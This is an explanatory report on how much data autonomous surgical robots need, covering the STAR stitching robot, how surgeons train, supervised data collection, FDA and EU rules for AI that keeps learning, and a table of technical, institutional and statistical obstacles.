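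Some people in the industry doubt that hours are the right measure of training data. 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), a report on a panel of Chinese robotics companies, describes targets of a million hours as impossible to verify, because many come from converting language-model token counts into hours. One panellist said that driving 100 km on an empty road might teach a model almost nothing, while a plastic bag at a busy market junction could expose a serious weakness. Similarly, a routine operation might teach a surgical model much less than one with a sudden bleed.

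There is no agreed total for robot data either. *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (量子位, 2026) reports a Chinese estimate from August 2026 that put the world's supply of high-quality robot interaction data at about 500,000 hours. That is half the size of NVIDIA's collection, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as high quality. Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026, yet the founders of a warehouse robot company still blame missing data for slow progress (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

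### Whether surgery needs that much data

Learning a single surgical task doesn't take the 100,000 years of data that Goldberg estimated for a robot that can do almost anything. A robot that clips the cystic duct uses a few instruments in one part of the body, and SRT-H learned that step on prepared pig organs from less than a day of recordings.

Surgical AI probably needs more than a month of continuous recording. To collect 100 examples of an anatomical variation that occurs in 1% of patients, developers would need to record operations on about 10,000 patients. At one hour per operation, that is 10,000 hours, or slightly more than a year of continuous recording. This is about 13 times the size of Open-H-Embodiment but nearly 90,000 times smaller than Goldberg's figure.

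The calculation is only a guide, because nobody knows how many examples of each variation a policy needs. Pretraining on other tasks might lower that number, while combinations of problems, such as unusual anatomy hidden by inflammation, would raise it.

### What STAR achieved with engineering

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, shows how much a surgical robot can do without learning from demonstrations. Bao and colleagues describe it as combining explicit perception, tracking, planning and control. Its developers reported in 2016 that it had stitched two ends of bowel together in open surgery on living pigs, and in 2022 that it had done the same in keyhole surgery on four pigs.

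1. The team marks the edges of the bowel with fluorescent dots that a near-infrared camera can see.
2. A three-dimensional camera measures the tissue, and a program calculates where each stitch should go.
3. A person checks the plan and approves it.
4. The robot places the stitches while the cameras track the tissue. If the tissue changes shape too much, the program proposes a new plan.

STAR used a motorised stitching tool that drives a curved needle in a circle. The tool avoided much of the needle handling that several learned policies failed at on the SutureBot task. In tests on artificial bowel, STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons.

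This strongly supports Goldberg's view that engineering can produce useful results before the data exist. STAR stitched bowel in living animals years before a learned policy removed a rabbit's appendix. But the team had to mark the tissue, and much of the engineering was specific to joining bowel. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* still lists STAR only under work on pigs.

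Engineered automation has gone further in bone surgery. According to the same review, commercial robots for joint replacement and spine surgery can follow predefined paths and keep instruments within virtual boundaries. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan stays accurate longer than a plan for bowel surgery.

Engineering each new task is expensive, but AI may reduce the cost. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, asks whether AI could build the robot's software instead of controlling the robot directly. Docca describes AI agents that write readable code for robots and use learned skills when needed. In surgery, people could inspect such code before an operation, which they can't easily do with a neural network. The code would still depend on accurate information about the tissue.

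### How surgeons learn from fewer cases

Surgeons learn to operate without thousands of hours of recordings, so learning surgery from a modest number of cases is possible in principle. General surgery trainees in the United States must complete at least 850 major operations, including 85 on the gallbladder and bile ducts.

Surgical trainees start with a great deal of experience from outside surgery. At 16 waking hours a day, someone who begins training at 26 has spent about 152,000 hours seeing, touching and moving things. They have also studied anatomy, and a teacher can warn them about a misplaced artery in one sentence. A policy trained only on demonstrations lacks this experience and knowledge, and it can't learn from a spoken warning.

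Large collections of recorded human movement could provide some of the experience that surgical robots lack. Human-1M contains more than six times as many hours as a new trainee has been awake, but it has no touch data. If pretraining on such data works for surgery as it has for household tasks, surgical demonstrations might only need to teach what is specific to operations. General robot training barely improved suturing in the 2025 and 2026 tests, but those models had trained on much less data than the newest ones.

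Trainees learn partly by making mistakes on patients while a senior surgeon watches and takes over when necessary, which also weakens the claim that nobody can learn this way. But patients can't be exposed to unsupervised failure on the scale of reinforcement learning. Trainees also usually know when to stop and ask for help, and a robot would have to do this reliably before a surgeon could supervise it in the same way.

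Robots have one clear advantage over new surgeons, who each have to learn from the beginning. Developers can copy a trained policy to every robot of the same kind, though any mistake in the policy would be copied too.

### Whether supervised robots could collect the data

If da Vinci robots performed one five-minute step by themselves in 1% of their 3.15 million annual procedures, they would produce about 2,600 hours of recordings a year, more than three times the length of Open-H-Embodiment.

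These recordings could be more useful than ordinary demonstrations. When a surgeon corrected the robot, the system would record both the situation that the policy's actions had led to and the right response. SRT-H's developers had to stage such situations by hand.

However, a robot must be safe enough to use before it can collect data. Goldberg says Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. If the 22 years of data all come from sorting, each machine handles about 500 packages an hour, so three drops would be an error rate of 0.6%. That is acceptable for parcels, but it is more than twice the rate of serious bile duct injuries from keyhole gallbladder surgery in older Americans.

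The data would also be biased. Surgeons would probably switch the robot on in easy cases and off in difficult ones, so the dataset would grow without covering the hardest operations. And when a surgeon took over, nobody would know whether the robot had been about to cause harm or the surgeon had been too cautious.

Developers could begin with steps that a surgeon can easily reverse, such as moving the camera or holding tissue aside, which the CUHK team's robot has already done in a living pig. These steps would provide video of real patients and experience in supervising the robot, but few examples of cutting. Cutting would require separate evidence.

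### What regulators ask for

A company can't simply install a learned policy on a hospital's robot and improve it during use. In the United States, a study of a device that poses a significant risk to patients needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a review board. To sell the device, the company must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use. How much evidence the FDA requires depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

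The FDA allows some updates after approval through a predetermined change control plan, which it explained in guidance first finalised in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs one.

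The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Its rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI in many medical devices, require representative data, automatic logs and human oversight. Developers of systems that keep learning must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

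Neither system sets a fixed number of operations that a surgical policy must complete. This gives regulators flexibility, but frequent updates remain difficult to evaluate. If a policy performs 500 operations a month and its developer updates it monthly, no version would reach the roughly 1,300 injury-free operations needed to show an injury rate below 0.23%. The developer would have to show that results from earlier versions still apply, or update the policy less often.

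*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* calls for new regulatory frameworks and trial methods, partly because of the challenges of adaptive AI. It adds that randomised trials in surgery are long and expensive, and suggests that continuously linking records from routine operations could supply some of the evidence.

### What would remove each obstacle

Engineers can solve the technical obstacles, but removing the institutional ones depends on hospitals, manufacturers and lawmakers. The statistical obstacles exist because some events are rare and surgery changes often.

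| Kind | Obstacle | What would remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Video and movement data are out of step | Recorders with a shared clock and access to the robot's data |
| Technical | Most recordings lack force | Force sensors in ordinary instruments |
| Technical | Simulated tissue is unrealistic | Measurements from living tissue, and tests of simulators against it |
| Technical | Labels take experts too long | Better labelling software, with experts checking difficult cases |
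| Institutional | Hospitals don't record or keep video | Funding for storage, and clear rules on consent and legal use |
| Institutional | Manufacturers keep movement logs | Purchase contracts or laws that give hospitals a usable copy |
| Statistical | Injuries and unusual anatomy are rare | Recording across many hospitals, with staged emergencies where realistic |
| Statistical | Low injury rates are hard to prove | Large trials, and monitoring after approval |
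| Statistical | Instruments and techniques change | Continuous recording, and new tests after each major change |

The technical obstacles look the most temporary. Researchers have already built synchronized recorders, and da Vinci robots have recently gained force feedback. How long the institutional obstacles last depends on people's decisions rather than on technical progress, so they could end quickly or persist for decades.

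Those decisions also affect how long the statistical obstacles last. If hospitals saved usable recordings of a tenth of the almost one million gallbladder removals in the United States each year, they would need slightly over five months to collect 43,500 recordings, enough to expect 100 serious bile duct injuries. A better model could not make those injuries happen sooner, but it might learn more from each one. Developers would still need new evidence of safety whenever they substantially changed the policy.
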